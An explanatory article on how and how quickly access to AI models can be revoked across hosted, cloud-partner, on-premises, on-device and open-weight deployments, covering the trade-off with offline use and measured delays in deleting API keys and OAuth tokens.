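# Rapid revocation of access to AI systems and the trade-off with offline use

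## Where AI models run and who can withdraw access

Revoking access to an AI model means withdrawing someone's permission to use it before that permission would have expired. Companies that sell access do this routinely, for instance when someone steals a customer's password, and governments sometimes order it. Whether and how quickly a revocation takes effect depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

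When someone uses Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, her browser sends each question to a data centre, where software looks up her account before the model computes an answer. If Anthropic closes the account, the next lookup fails and she gets an error message. Another person downloaded a similar model last month and runs it on a laptop with the wireless switched off. The model's publisher can cancel his licence, post a warning or delete the file from its own website, but the laptop will keep producing answers because it is offline and the model runs without contacting the publisher.

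The revocation delay is the time between the decision to withdraw access and the last use under the old permission. It can be seconds for a chatbot user, but it has no upper limit for someone running a model offline on a laptop.

### Basic terms

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, billions of them in a large one. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a readable copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Running a model is called inference. The computer does a great deal of arithmetic with the weights to turn an input into an output, and this requires no contact with the developer. Offline use means running a model while it has no contact with whoever grants permission to use it. A hosted model, by contrast, runs on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and people use it over a network.

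Programs send requests to a hosted model on the provider's computers through an API (application programming interface). The provider keeps an account for each customer, which records who they are, what they may use and what they owe. The customer's program attaches an API key, a long secret string, to each request so that the provider can tell which account it comes from. The provider identifies the customer only by this key, so anyone who copies it can make requests that are charged to the customer.

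Hash functions and digital signatures are two cryptographic tools that matter for what follows. A hash function turns any file or text into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can in practice find a second input that gives it too. A provider can therefore store the hash of an API key instead of the key itself, and a user can hash a downloaded weight file to check that nobody has altered it. To create a digital signature, the signer signs a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the message and that it has not changed since. Checking a signature needs no network, so signed permissions are useful on a disconnected machine, but the signature will still pass the check there after the signer decides to withdraw the permission.

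### Five arrangements

The table runs from the arrangement that gives the provider most control to the one that gives it least.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Where the permission check happens | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model | The developer | On the developer's servers | The developer |
| A cloud partner hosts the model | The partner | On the partner's servers | The partner; the customer's own administrator; the developer by way of the partner |
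| The model runs in a customer's data centre | The customer's site, sometimes on the provider's hardware | On site, or with the provider if there is a connection | The customer; the provider if it can reach the machines or built in a limit beforehand |
| The model runs on a phone or laptop | The user's device, usually inside an app | In the app, if anywhere | The user; the provider once the device connects |
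| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nowhere | Each holder, for that holder's copy |

When the developer hosts the model, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse any of them. Policy researchers call a deliberate use of this position "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Shevlane's work on the idea as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which ranks ways of releasing a model from closed to open, adds that an API lets the provider track users' activity for risky behaviour and limit how fast they send requests.

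The argument for keeping models behind such an interface predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed "central access licensing" as an alternative to publication, when openness was the norm in machine learning. Companies already sold image recognition this way. The report noted that a central provider could slow requests down until mass attacks were no longer worthwhile, and could write terms of use that gave it grounds for legal action. It also noted drawbacks. A patient user might reconstruct the model from its answers, honest researchers would be unable to see how it worked, and the few organisations in charge could abuse their position. Some participants in the workshop behind the report thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

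The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly answers whether people without access to a hosted model could build an equivalent themselves. It reports that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable models on prominent benchmarks. Losing a hosted model therefore sets a determined user back by less than a year of progress, if that user has the hardware to run a downloadable one.

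Selling a model through a cloud provider complicates the question of who can withdraw access. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Claude by two routes. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the computers that run the model and sets the limits on use. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages, while AWS checks the customer's identity and handles billing. On this second route, AWS can cut off a customer by rejecting the login, and Anthropic can do so by declining to run the request.

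According to Anthropic's developer guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run inference on Bedrock, and Amazon decides which customers qualify for each model. If Anthropic wanted to withdraw access urgently, it would presumably have to go through Amazon, and contacting Amazon and following their contract would add to the delay. The customer's administrator can also withdraw access, because the administrator grants programmers the right to call particular models. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for dealing with dangers that appear after a model's release, advises developers to keep control over access and to take care wherever a partner can obtain the weights.

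The term "on-premises" covers two quite different ways of running a model in the customer's own data centre. Google was the first to offer a proprietary frontier model on-premises. When it announced the plan for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had no equivalent for their latest models. Google's product has a connected version, in which Google manages the hardware inside the customer's building, and an air-gapped version, for networks with no connection to the internet. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* says the air-gapped version needs no external network, and Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the product, says it runs on hardware that Google supplies.

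For revocation, the connected version is similar to ordinary hosting, because the provider's instructions can still reach it. To revoke access on the air-gapped version, Google would have to send a person or rely on a limit it built in before delivery. A provider can also deliver the weights encrypted, so that only a protected part of the processor (a trusted execution environment) reads them. The customer then has the file but cannot copy the model out of it.

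A phone or laptop belongs to the user, who may never reconnect it to the provider. The provider can ship an app that must get permission each time it starts, or an update that deletes the model, but both need a connection. A July 2026 article on AI "kill switches" at the legal publisher Mondaq names two conditions for switching off a local device: there must be remote access to it, and the user must not have tampered with it to block the command. Model size can help the provider a little because, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* points out, a model can be too large for most people to run even when they are free to download it.

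Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it without any check on whether they have permission. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits with deterring many casual misusers, but they cannot recall copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. Some models, such as the multilingual BLOOM, have licences that restrict what users may do, but a breach gives the publisher a legal claim and does not stop the model from running. Finding the users is also hard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes models that pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across borders. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the developer would likewise be unable to withdraw access, and the thief could remove the safeguards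 and would not be bound by any licence. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights.

### Kinds of withdrawal

People use "cut off" for several things that work differently. A suspension is a withdrawal of access that the provider intends to reverse, perhaps after an investigation or a payment. Suspension and permanent revocation require the same technical change, which is to make a check that used to succeed start failing, and the same obstacles slow both.

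With expiry, the grantor sets an end time when it gives the permission, and the permission lapses at that time unless somebody renews it. For example, the temporary logins that Anthropic describes for Bedrock last at most 12 hours. Expiry is also the only way to end access that a machine can enforce without receiving a message, provided its clock is right.

Retirement ends access to a version of a model for all its users on a date the provider has announced. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages. An active model is fully supported, a legacy model no longer gets updates, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement, and requests to a retired model fail. Customers get an email before a model is retired. The dates apply only where Anthropic operates the service. Cloud partners set their own dates, according to Anthropic's *Claude on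 Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, so a version retired on one service may still run on another.

When a model refuses a request, or a filter around it blocks the answer, the user still has permission to use the model, and their next request may go through. A model trained to refuse certain requests also refuses them offline, because the learned behavior is stored in its weights. If the weights are open, however, users can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

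A provider can cut off one user, a group of users, one capability, one version of a model or the whole service. O'Brien and colleagues group the options similarly and add two more, a cap on how often people may use the model and a ban on particular uses, such as high-stakes applications. Withdrawing a capability might mean filtering certain outputs or reducing the amount of text the model can take in at once. Their most extreme option is full shutdown, which can include destroying the model.

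Their worked example shows why a company might use the finer tools. A hypothetical company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. This lets programmers build agents that work for long periods without a human, and journalists discover that a political faction is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, which it can exempt because it had already put them on an approved list. It calls safety-critical customers who were missing from the list to discuss what other systems they can fall back on.

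To cut off a group, a provider likewise has to be able to tell who belongs to it. When a US government order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, the company had no way to separate them from Americans, according to Mondaq, and disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so the company could withdraw specific models without affecting the rest.

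Only hosted models allow such fine-grained control. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their plan because they judged that the restrictions would be largely unenforceable there.

### Why providers revoke and why customers go offline

How quickly access needs to be revoked depends on the reason. A stolen API key is urgent because the thief can run up charges or extract answers for as long as it works, so a system that takes a day to cut somebody off is close to useless against the thief. Misuse in progress is also urgent, such as a customer using a model to break into other people's computers. A newly found safety flaw may be urgent for everyone at once, and the remedy may be to withdraw a capability or a version while leaving every account open. Sanctions and export controls come with their own deadlines, which can be immediate. An unpaid bill can wait for a few reminders, so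 a one-day delay in cutting off access is fine.

Contracts usually let the provider withdraw access. Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits or that has become materially more expensive to provide, and they exclude liability for the customer's resulting losses.

Some customers want a model that runs without the provider to keep their documents secret. A law firm or an intelligence agency may be unwilling to send its documents to anybody else's computers. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean public bodies, including the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, among the early adopters of Google's on-premises Gemini. Other customers work where there is no connection, such as on a ship or down a mine. Customers may also want to keep working if the provider's service is interrupted.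 In a hypothetical example published by Mondaq, an accountancy practice uses an AI agent to handle the intake of new clients, including compliance checks and engagement letters. The firm could manage without the agent for a few days, but an outage of weeks or months could be disastrous.

The last reason is distrust of the provider, or of the government that can give it orders. The June 2026 order cut off British customers without warning, and Mondaq concludes that reliance on American AI has become a security problem for the United Kingdom. Moving the servers to Britain would not solve the problem, because a company can shut down a service there from abroad.

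These motives conflict with revocation to very different degrees. A ship's captain doesn't object to revocation itself and would probably accept any scheme that let the ship check in at each port. An agency that cares about secrecy could also accept revocation if the check revealed nothing about its work. A customer who distrusts the provider wants a system the provider cannot switch off, so a better method of remote revocation makes the product worse for that customer.

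## Why instant revocation and offline use conflict

A provider cannot instantly revoke access to a model that works offline, even if the user, such as a ship's captain, has no objection to revocation. Better engineering would not remove this conflict, because a disconnected machine cannot receive notice that access has been revoked.

Suppose a medical charity runs a model on laptops in its field hospitals to translate for patients and check drug doses. Each laptop regularly contacts the provider's server to confirm that it still has permission. At one hospital, a storm takes down the satellite link. At another, a thief steals a laptop while a nurse is logged in, then turns off its wireless connection. The provider wants the first hospital to keep its model and the thief to lose it, but the software on both laptops detects the same conditions, a logged-in user and no reply from the server.

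### From misuse to cut-off

Four things have to happen before the thief loses access to the model. Somebody has to notice the theft (detection), the provider has to decide to withdraw permission (decision), the revocation message has to reach the laptop (transmission), and the laptop has to stop running the model (enforcement). The revocation delay starts once the provider has decided, so it covers only transmission and enforcement.

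Much of the research on revocation concerns certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular person or website. *A Taxonomy of Certificate Status Information* lists identifying the need to revoke as a separate task, and says the operator must give outsiders a way to report problems. This task can take longer than all the others. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, point out that a thief may hold a private key long before anyone discovers the loss, and that even a scheme that delivers revocation notices instantly can't help during that time.

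Detection and decision can both happen while the laptop is offline. The nurse can report the theft by phone, and the provider can cancel the permission on its own server a minute later. However, a provider that finds misuse by examining customers' requests cannot see those made on an offline laptop, so it has to learn of the misuse some other way. Transmission and enforcement always need a connection, because the laptop cannot act on a notice it has not received.

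A delay in revoking access matters more when the user is a program. API Evangelist (2026) calculates that software taking 100 actions a second can take 90,000 during a 15-minute login. A short-lived permission therefore limits the damage only if something also limits how fast the software acts and how much harm each action can do.

### The argument

Let D be the length of time for which the laptop will run the model without contact. The argument has four premises:

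1. The laptop can get news of a revocation only through a message from outside.
2. While the laptop is out of contact, no message arrives.
3. Everything the software can examine is therefore the same whether or not the provider has revoked the permission.
4. Software with the same inputs does the same thing.

So if the laptop works offline for time D when its permission is valid, it also works offline for that long when the provider has withdrawn the permission. Revocation can therefore take up to D.

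Revoking access changes a record on the provider's server, but nothing changes on the laptop until it receives a message, which could be a radio signal, a memory stick or a visit from a technician. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, proved a general version of this for computers that communicate only by messages. They define a computer as "knowing" a fact if the fact holds in every possible history of the whole system that looks the same from that computer. They show that a computer can come to know a fact that depends only on events elsewhere, such as a revocation, only if it receives a message. They also show that a computer's next internal step depends only on its own history, so it will take the same step in any two histories that look the same to it.

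Suppose D is 72 hours and the laptop last reached the server at 8:00 on Monday. The thief takes it at 8:05 and switches off the wireless. The provider revokes the permission at 10:30, but the laptop keeps working until 8:00 on Thursday, so the revocation delay is 69.5 hours. In general, if the provider revokes the permission a time r after the last contact, the delay is D − r, which is close to D when r is small. Reporting the theft sooner would not have helped, because the laptop stops working at 8:00 on Thursday whether the nurse calls after five minutes or on Wednesday.

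Making the software stop at random does not resolve the conflict. It could stop with a probability of 10% in each hour without contact, but it would then stop the hospital's laptop as often as the thief's. A clock lets the software measure the time since its last contact and enforce a limit of D, but that time is just as long in the storm as in the theft. The argument assumes that the thief cannot alter the software or the clock. A thief who can may exceed D, so providers use tamper-resistant hardware.

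Setting D to zero gives instant revocation but no offline use. *A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities* (Boneh, Ding and colleagues, 2001) describes such a system, in which an online mediator has to take part whenever somebody uses a private key. Revocation is immediate because the mediator can stop taking part. A hospital that depended on such a mediator would be unable to use its model whenever its satellite link failed. If D is unlimited, the hospital can keep using the model through any storm, but the thief can also keep using it forever.

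### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it keeps running when it cannot check permission, and fails closed if it stops. If permission lasts for time D, the system fails open until the permission expires and fails closed after that. All three designs treat the hospital and the thief the same way when the system cannot check permission.

| Design | Hospital that has lost its link | Thief who has switched off the wireless |
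|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Keeps the model | Keeps the model |
| Fail closed at once | Loses the model | Loses the model |
| Fail closed after time D | Keeps the model until D runs out | Keeps the model until D runs out |

Web browsers show the problem with failing open. When someone visits her bank's website, the browser receives the bank's certificate and can check with the issuer that it is still valid. Schulman, Levin and Spring (2014), in *RevCast*, report that browsers and similar software typically treat a failure to reach the issuer as an ordinary connection problem and carry on. But an attacker who can intercept the customer's traffic to impersonate the bank can almost certainly block the check too, so it fails to protect her from the attack it is meant to prevent.

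Failing closed prevents this, but it gives a different attacker a way to cause an outage. Someone who wants to deprive the field hospital of its model can jam the satellite link, and the laptop will stop once D runs out. He can also flood the provider's server with traffic until it stops responding, which eventually stops every customer's machines, beginning with those that have gone longest without contact. If D is zero, the hospital loses the model for as long as the jamming lasts. If D is 72 hours and the laptop has just checked in, the attacker has to keep jamming for three days before the laptop stops, but a thief who took the laptop could also use the model for those three days.

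An attacker could also try to send a false revocation. A digital signature on each notice prevents simple forgery, but the attacker may be able to trick the genuine service into sending a false one. Android's Remote Lock, for example, lets the owner of a lost phone lock it from any web browser. According to Google's *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (2026), owners can now add a security question so that nobody else can start a lock.

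### Limits on the age of a permission

Stubblebine (1995), in *Recent-secure authentication*, dealt with revocation in networks where the news may arrive late or not at all. His method is to limit the age of the evidence that a computer will accept. A trusted authority signs a statement that somebody's permission is good and puts the time on it. One of his later patents, *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, gives the test as a formula:

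|t_now − t_stamp| ≤ δ

Here t_now is the time of the check, t_stamp is the time on the statement and δ is the maximum age allowed. In Stubblebine's worked example, δ is 20 minutes. At 9:30 the authority signs a statement that a user, John, is in good standing, and at 10:00 it signs another that he is not. At 10:15 John asks a file server for access and presents the 9:30 statement. It is 45 minutes old, so the server rejects it, fetches the newer one and denies him access. If the server had been unable to fetch anything, it could still have refused him because his statement was too old.

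John could have used the 9:30 statement until 9:50, even if the authority had revoked it at 9:31. On an offline laptop, δ corresponds to D. Stubblebine rejected relying on notices alone, sent only when a permission changes, because an adversary could block them. He allowed them in addition to the age limit, which still applies if a notice is blocked, because a notice that arrives shortens the delay. He noted that a large system cannot reduce the delay to zero even with every machine connected, because messages take time to travel. The method also requires the computers' clocks to agree, since a faulty clock can make an old statement appear new.

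Li and Feigenbaum treat the age limit as a choice about risk, since a shorter limit leaves less time for misuse but requires more communication. Rivest, in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, argues that whoever accepts the certificate should set the limit, because that party suffers if the certificate is out of date. His example is an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room, which may require proof of employment no more than a day old. His reasoning does not carry over directly to an offline model, because the software that checks the permission runs on a laptop the user controls, while the harm from an out-of-date permission may fall on the provider or third parties.

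### The parallel with distributed databases

Database researchers have a closely related result, usually called the CAP theorem. Berkeley computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved it two years later in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency means that anyone who reads data after a change is complete gets the new value or a later one. Availability means that every working computer answers every request it receives. In a partition, the network splits into parts and loses every message between them.

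Gilbert and Lynch assume that a system has all three properties and derive a contradiction. They divide the computers into two groups and assume that the network loses all messages between them. Somebody changes a value in one group, and the change must go through because the system is available. Somebody later reads the value in the other group, which must answer for the same reason. No message about the change has reached the second group, so its computers return the old value and the system is inconsistent. The proof applies to the stolen laptop if the change is the revocation and the read is the laptop's check of its permission. Gilbert and Lynch also prove the result for computers whose clocks all run at the same rate, so timers do not remove the problem.

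The analogy is loose in some respects. In the theorem, availability means that the system keeps answering however long the partition lasts, whereas an offline permission keeps the model available only for a time D. The laptop gives up consistency until D runs out and gives up availability after that. The theorem does not state that revocation can take up to D, although the same reasoning about indistinguishable histories leads to that conclusion. The theorem also treats all errors alike, whereas a permission can leave the model running for a thief or take it away from a hospital, and a provider may consider one of these errors much worse than the other.

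Gilbert and Lynch also describe a practical compromise. Each computer asks a central one for the current value and waits as long as a reply could take. If none comes, it uses the last value it received; that is, it fails open. They prove that this algorithm can guarantee an end to out-of-date answers once the network has delivered every message for longer than some fixed time. That would suit the hospital, whose laptop would catch up soon after the satellite link returned. It would not stop the thief, who never reconnects and so never has the period of reliable communication that the guarantee requires.

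### Possible ways around the conflict

A laptop can receive revocations without sending any data. Schulman and colleagues built RevCast, which broadcasts certificate revocations over FM radio on the channel that carries song titles to car stereos. They tested it on a 3-kilowatt commercial station. The channel carries only 421.8 bits per second, but one transmitter can cover a radius of roughly 100 miles. Using records of real revocations by 621 certificate issuers, they found that receivers would nearly always be no more than tens of seconds out of date. Nobody can tell who is listening, so the method might even suit an agency that refuses to let any data leave its building.

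Radio silence, however, could mean either that nobody has revoked anything or that somebody is blocking the broadcast. Each issuer in RevCast therefore signs a "nothing-now" message whenever it has no revocations to announce, and a receiver that stops getting these messages can tell that its information is going out of date. For a field hospital with good reception, a broadcast like this could cut D from days to perhaps a minute without the laptop having to transmit.

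The thief can take the laptop out of range or remove its antenna, and it then receives the same information as a laptop in a hospital that the signal doesn't reach. Schulman and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to block the radio and the internet at the same time, and that regulators can locate and prosecute people who jam a station. This is a good defence for a browser user whose attacker is elsewhere on the network, but a weak one against a thief who is holding the receiver. Couriers are a slower second channel. If a supply truck brings a signed renewal on a memory stick every week, the hospital can keep working with a D of a little over a week.

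The argument does not depend on why the messages fail to arrive, so a deliberate disconnection has the same effect as a storm. But deliberate disconnection makes the worst case more common, because a thief switches off the wireless at once and gets nearly all of D, whereas a storm comes at a random moment. Phone makers already face this problem. According to Google's *Protect your personal data against theft*, a Remote Lock request sent to an offline phone takes effect only when the phone comes back online. Google therefore also offers Offline Device Lock, which locks the screen after a short period of offline use and needs no message.

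Offline Device Lock fails closed, but after a false alarm the owner only has to type her PIN, which takes a few seconds. A hospital laptop could likewise ask for a passphrase after an hour without contact. The software could then tell the nurse from the thief, because only the nurse knows the passphrase. This doesn't help if the provider wants to withdraw permission from the charity itself, for example because of sanctions or because a doctor is misusing the model, since the people it wants to stop know the passphrase.

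The laptop might also detect the misuse itself. Android's Theft Detection Lock uses the phone's motion sensors, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth to recognise when somebody snatches it and runs, cycles or drives away, and then locks the screen. BGR's *Android 16's New Theft Protection Features* reports that Google has turned the feature on by default for new Android devices activated in Brazil. A laptop could similarly check its location or scan the user's prompts for signs of misuse. It can then stop without waiting for a message from outside, because the evidence is already on the machine.

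Such a lock follows a rule written in advance and can respond only to events that leave a trace on the device. A theft may leave one, but a new export order, a newly discovered flaw or an unpaid bill does not, so revoking access for those reasons still requires sending the laptop a message. False alarms are also likely. Google warns that some everyday activities resemble a phone being snatched, and tells users to unlock the phone and carry on. Hospital staff running from shelling with a laptop would produce much the same motion readings as a thief, and they may have no time to unlock the screen.

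The laptop could lose functions in stages rather than all at once. Rivest proposed something similar for certificates, with three phases. In the guaranteed phase, the issuer stands by the certificate whatever happens. In the probable phase, the issuer expects the certificate to be good, and verifiers can accept it when little is at stake, though a careful one may ask for a newer certificate. After that, the certificate has expired. The charity's laptop could run the full model for one day without contact, offer only translation and dose checks for another 30 days, and then stop.

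The original argument still applies, but to each function separately. Revoking the full model takes at most a day, and revoking translation takes up to 31 days. The thief and the hospital go through the same stages, so the arrangement is useful only if the functions the hospital needs most are not the ones that make the stolen model dangerous. Translation easily meets this condition. Detailed knowledge of infectious diseases may not, because a hospital in an outbreak could need the same answers that the provider most wants to keep from a thief.

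## Cutting off a hosted model: keys, tokens and delegated authority

The provider of a hosted model can refuse the next request, so revocation could in principle be immediate, unlike on a disconnected laptop. In a large service it usually takes seconds or minutes, because the service runs on many computers in several countries and each, like the laptop, can act on a revocation only after a message about it arrives. These delays are shorter than the laptop's, and the provider can do more about them.

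### The path of one request

Suppose the medical charity's head office uses a hosted model to summarise reports from its hospitals. A contractor accidentally publishes the API key on a website. The charity notices and deletes the key at 10:00, while a stranger who copied it is sending requests.

Each request first reaches a gateway, a server between the internet and the machines that run the model. The gateway hashes the key, finds the matching record, and reads which account the key belongs to and what that account may do. Many systems divide this work between components. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, recommends separating the component that intercepts a request from the one that decides whether to permit it. Security staff can then change the rules in one place, but the gateway has to fetch each decision from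 another machine.

To save time, the gateway may cache, or keep a copy of, a recent decision. If it keeps decisions for 60 seconds and last looked up the stranger's key at 9:59:50, it will accept the key until 10:00:50 without checking the record again. The provider can send gateways a message to discard the copy, but a gateway that misses the message will keep accepting the key until the copy expires.

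The record usually exists in several copies. A provider with data centres in America, Europe and Asia may keep a key database in each region, so that a request from Singapore does not have to wait for a reply from Virginia. The charity's deletion changes one copy first and then spreads to the others. Engineers call this eventual consistency, because the copies will eventually agree but may differ for a while. If the stranger's request reaches a region that has not yet received the deletion, the key still works.

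After the check, the gateway passes the request to a machine that holds the model, which generates the answer a piece at a time. This machine usually does not check the key again. A request that passed the check just before the key was deleted can therefore keep producing text afterwards, and a batch job that works through thousands of documents can continue for hours. To stop this work, the provider has to record which running jobs belong to which key and cancel those that belong to the deleted key.

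These delays add up. If the deletion takes 5 seconds to reach every region, gateways keep decisions for 60 seconds and the longest request runs for 10 minutes, the stranger's last answer could finish 11 minutes and 5 seconds after the charity deleted the key. Cancelling running requests would cut this to 65 seconds. If the gateways also checked their regional database on every request, it would fall to 5 seconds.

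A customer who buys access through a cloud partner depends on the partner's system instead. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work* describes two kinds of key for the models on Bedrock. A long-term key belongs to a user record that AWS creates for it. A short-term key works only in the region where the customer generated it, and expires after 12 hours or when the login session used to create it ends, whichever comes first. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* explains that a short-term key is a pre-signed URL, a web address that contains a cryptographic signature.

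The remedies for theft differ accordingly. According to AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*, administrators can deactivate, reset or delete a stolen long-term key. To stop a stolen short-term key, they attach a rule to the identity that generated it. The rule can forbid that identity to make calls with such keys, or it can reject every session that began before a chosen time. In AWS's example, the session rule denies all actions on all resources, so any legitimate program running under the same identity also stops until it logs in again. A thief who holds only a Bedrock key cannot reactivate a long-term key through the API, because that requires ordinary AWS credentials.

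Customers can also share their customised models with other AWS accounts. AWS's *Revoke access to a shared model* describes how the owner withdraws that access by deleting the share, but does not specify how soon the other account loses the model.

A reseller buys access under its own key and sells it on, so the provider may see only one customer where there are hundreds. To stop one of those users, the provider must either ask the reseller to do it, which means waiting for a person to act, or delete the reseller's key and cut off all of them.

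### How long deleted keys keep working

The best public measurements of how long deleted keys keep working are for Google. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, describes 10 trials that he ran over two days for the security company Aikido. In each one he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until no valid reply had come back for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range from nearly 8 to nearly 23. Google told users on its deletion screen that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

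Access declined unevenly. One minute after the key was deleted, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Even a 5% success rate is enough for a thief who keeps trying, since at five requests a second, one succeeds every four seconds on average.

Leon then deleted keys while sending requests simultaneously from virtual machines in the United States, Europe and Asia. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of the American machine's requests succeeded, 60% of the European machine's and 32% of the Asian machine's. Over the full period, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the other two. He could not tell from outside whether caches, routing or something else caused the gap. He also could not rule out that an attacker sending requests faster would find a server that accepted the key for longer than 23 minutes.

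The delay was the same for keys to Gemini as for keys to Google's maps and databases, but it varied with the type of credential. A newer format of Gemini key stopped working after about a minute, and the keys of service accounts, which Google provides for programs, stopped after about 5 seconds. Leon concludes that Google could revoke the older keys faster too, since it runs all three types at the same scale. The argument that this is technically possible is persuasive, but an outsider cannot judge how much of Google's infrastructure would have to change.

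Google had closed Leon's report as "won't fix" because, as he understood it, the delay was a known property of the system. He published his findings on May 21, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), and the next day Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its most urgent category. Leon advises customers to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to watch for use of the key during that time.

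Researchers have found shorter delays elsewhere. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* puts the delay in enforcing a change to AWS permissions at about 4 seconds, and Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* puts it at a few seconds. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a personal blog post, reports small tests on three other clouds. The figures below come from different methods, so differences of a few seconds between them mean little.

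| What the tester withdrew | Evidence | Time until it stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key, older format | Leon, 10 trials | 8 to 23 minutes |
| Google API key, newer Gemini format | Leon, shorter test | About 1 minute |
| Google service-account key | Leon, shorter test | About 5 seconds |
| Google service account | Kabinet, informal test | About 5 seconds |
| AWS permissions | Agavriloae | About 4 seconds |
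| Microsoft user account | Kabinet, two runs | 9 and 14 seconds |
| Alibaba Cloud permissions | Kabinet, one run | About 7 seconds |

Leon notes that even the 4-second delay at AWS was long enough for someone to use a deleted access key to create new credentials, which would keep working after the old key stopped. Typical delays also understate the worst case. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, which covers its service for managing encryption keys, says that changes usually spread in less than a few seconds but can take several minutes.

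Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for OpenAI or Anthropic. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is it possible that I can still use a key*, one user reports that a deleted key still worked occasionally and suspects a cache. That would fit the pattern at Google, but it is a single complaint with no timings.

### Looking up a key or trusting a token

A provider could remove most of the propagation delay by having every gateway check one central database on every request. This would slow requests and add load, and a fault in the database would affect every customer.

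The usual alternative is a self-contained token, a signed credential that a service can verify without contacting the issuer. The charity's software logs in at 9:00 with its long-lived key and receives a token stating that account 4821 may use a certain model until 9:15. The software attaches the token to each request, and the gateway checks the signature and the time itself. When the token expires, the software uses the long-lived key to get another.

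Suppose a provider has 50,000 active customers who together send 10,000 requests a second. Checking every request against a database requires 10,000 queries a second, while giving each customer a new token every 15 minutes requires issuing only about 56 tokens a second. Checking a token's signature also takes a small fraction of a millisecond, whereas querying a database on another continent can take a fifth of a second.

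| Design | Work on each request | If the key database fails | Delay before the gateway refuses a revoked customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central lookup | A query to the database | All requests fail, or all pass unchecked | Almost none |
| Lookup with a cache | A query only when the cached decision is too old | Recently used keys work until the cache runs out | Up to the life of the cached decision, plus time for the change to spread |
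| Self-contained token | A signature check | Existing tokens work until they expire | Up to the remaining life of the token |
| Self-contained token and a list of revoked tokens | A signature check and a search of a local list | Existing tokens work, and the list goes out of date | Time for the list to reach the gateway |

A self-contained token is a small-scale offline permission, and the gateway that accepts it is in the same position as the hospital laptop. A list of revoked tokens restores some control, and it can stay short because each entry can be removed once its token would have expired. AWS's rule against sessions that began before a chosen time serves the same purpose but needs only one date per identity instead of a list.

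The case for avoiding lookups is weaker for hosted AI than for most web services. A fifth of a second matters to a service that answers in a few milliseconds, but a customer would barely notice it when a large model may take several seconds to answer. The model also uses far more computing power than a database query. The stronger argument for tokens is that customers can keep using the model when the database fails. A provider could reasonably use tokens for ordinary requests and require a fresh lookup for the capabilities it would most urgently want to withdraw.

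### OAuth and pushed events

Programs increasingly act for people on other companies' services, and most get permission through OAuth. This standard lets a user give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. She approves the request at an authorisation server, which issues the program an access token and often a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. According to South, developers have also settled on OAuth for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

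OAuth has a standard request for asking the authorisation server to cancel a token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that the effect depends on how quickly the revocation reaches the services that accept the token, and on whether they check for it every time the token is used. Suppose an agent receives a 15-minute access token for a user's email account at 9:00, and the user revokes the agent's access at 9:02. The authorisation server will refuse to issue another token, but if the email service only verifies signatures, the agent can keep reading the user's messages until the token expires at 9:15.

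Introspection closes this gap. The email service sends the token to the authorisation server, which reports whether it is still active. This is a form of lookup and has the same drawbacks. If the email service stores the reply for five minutes to reduce traffic, revocation can again be delayed by up to five minutes.

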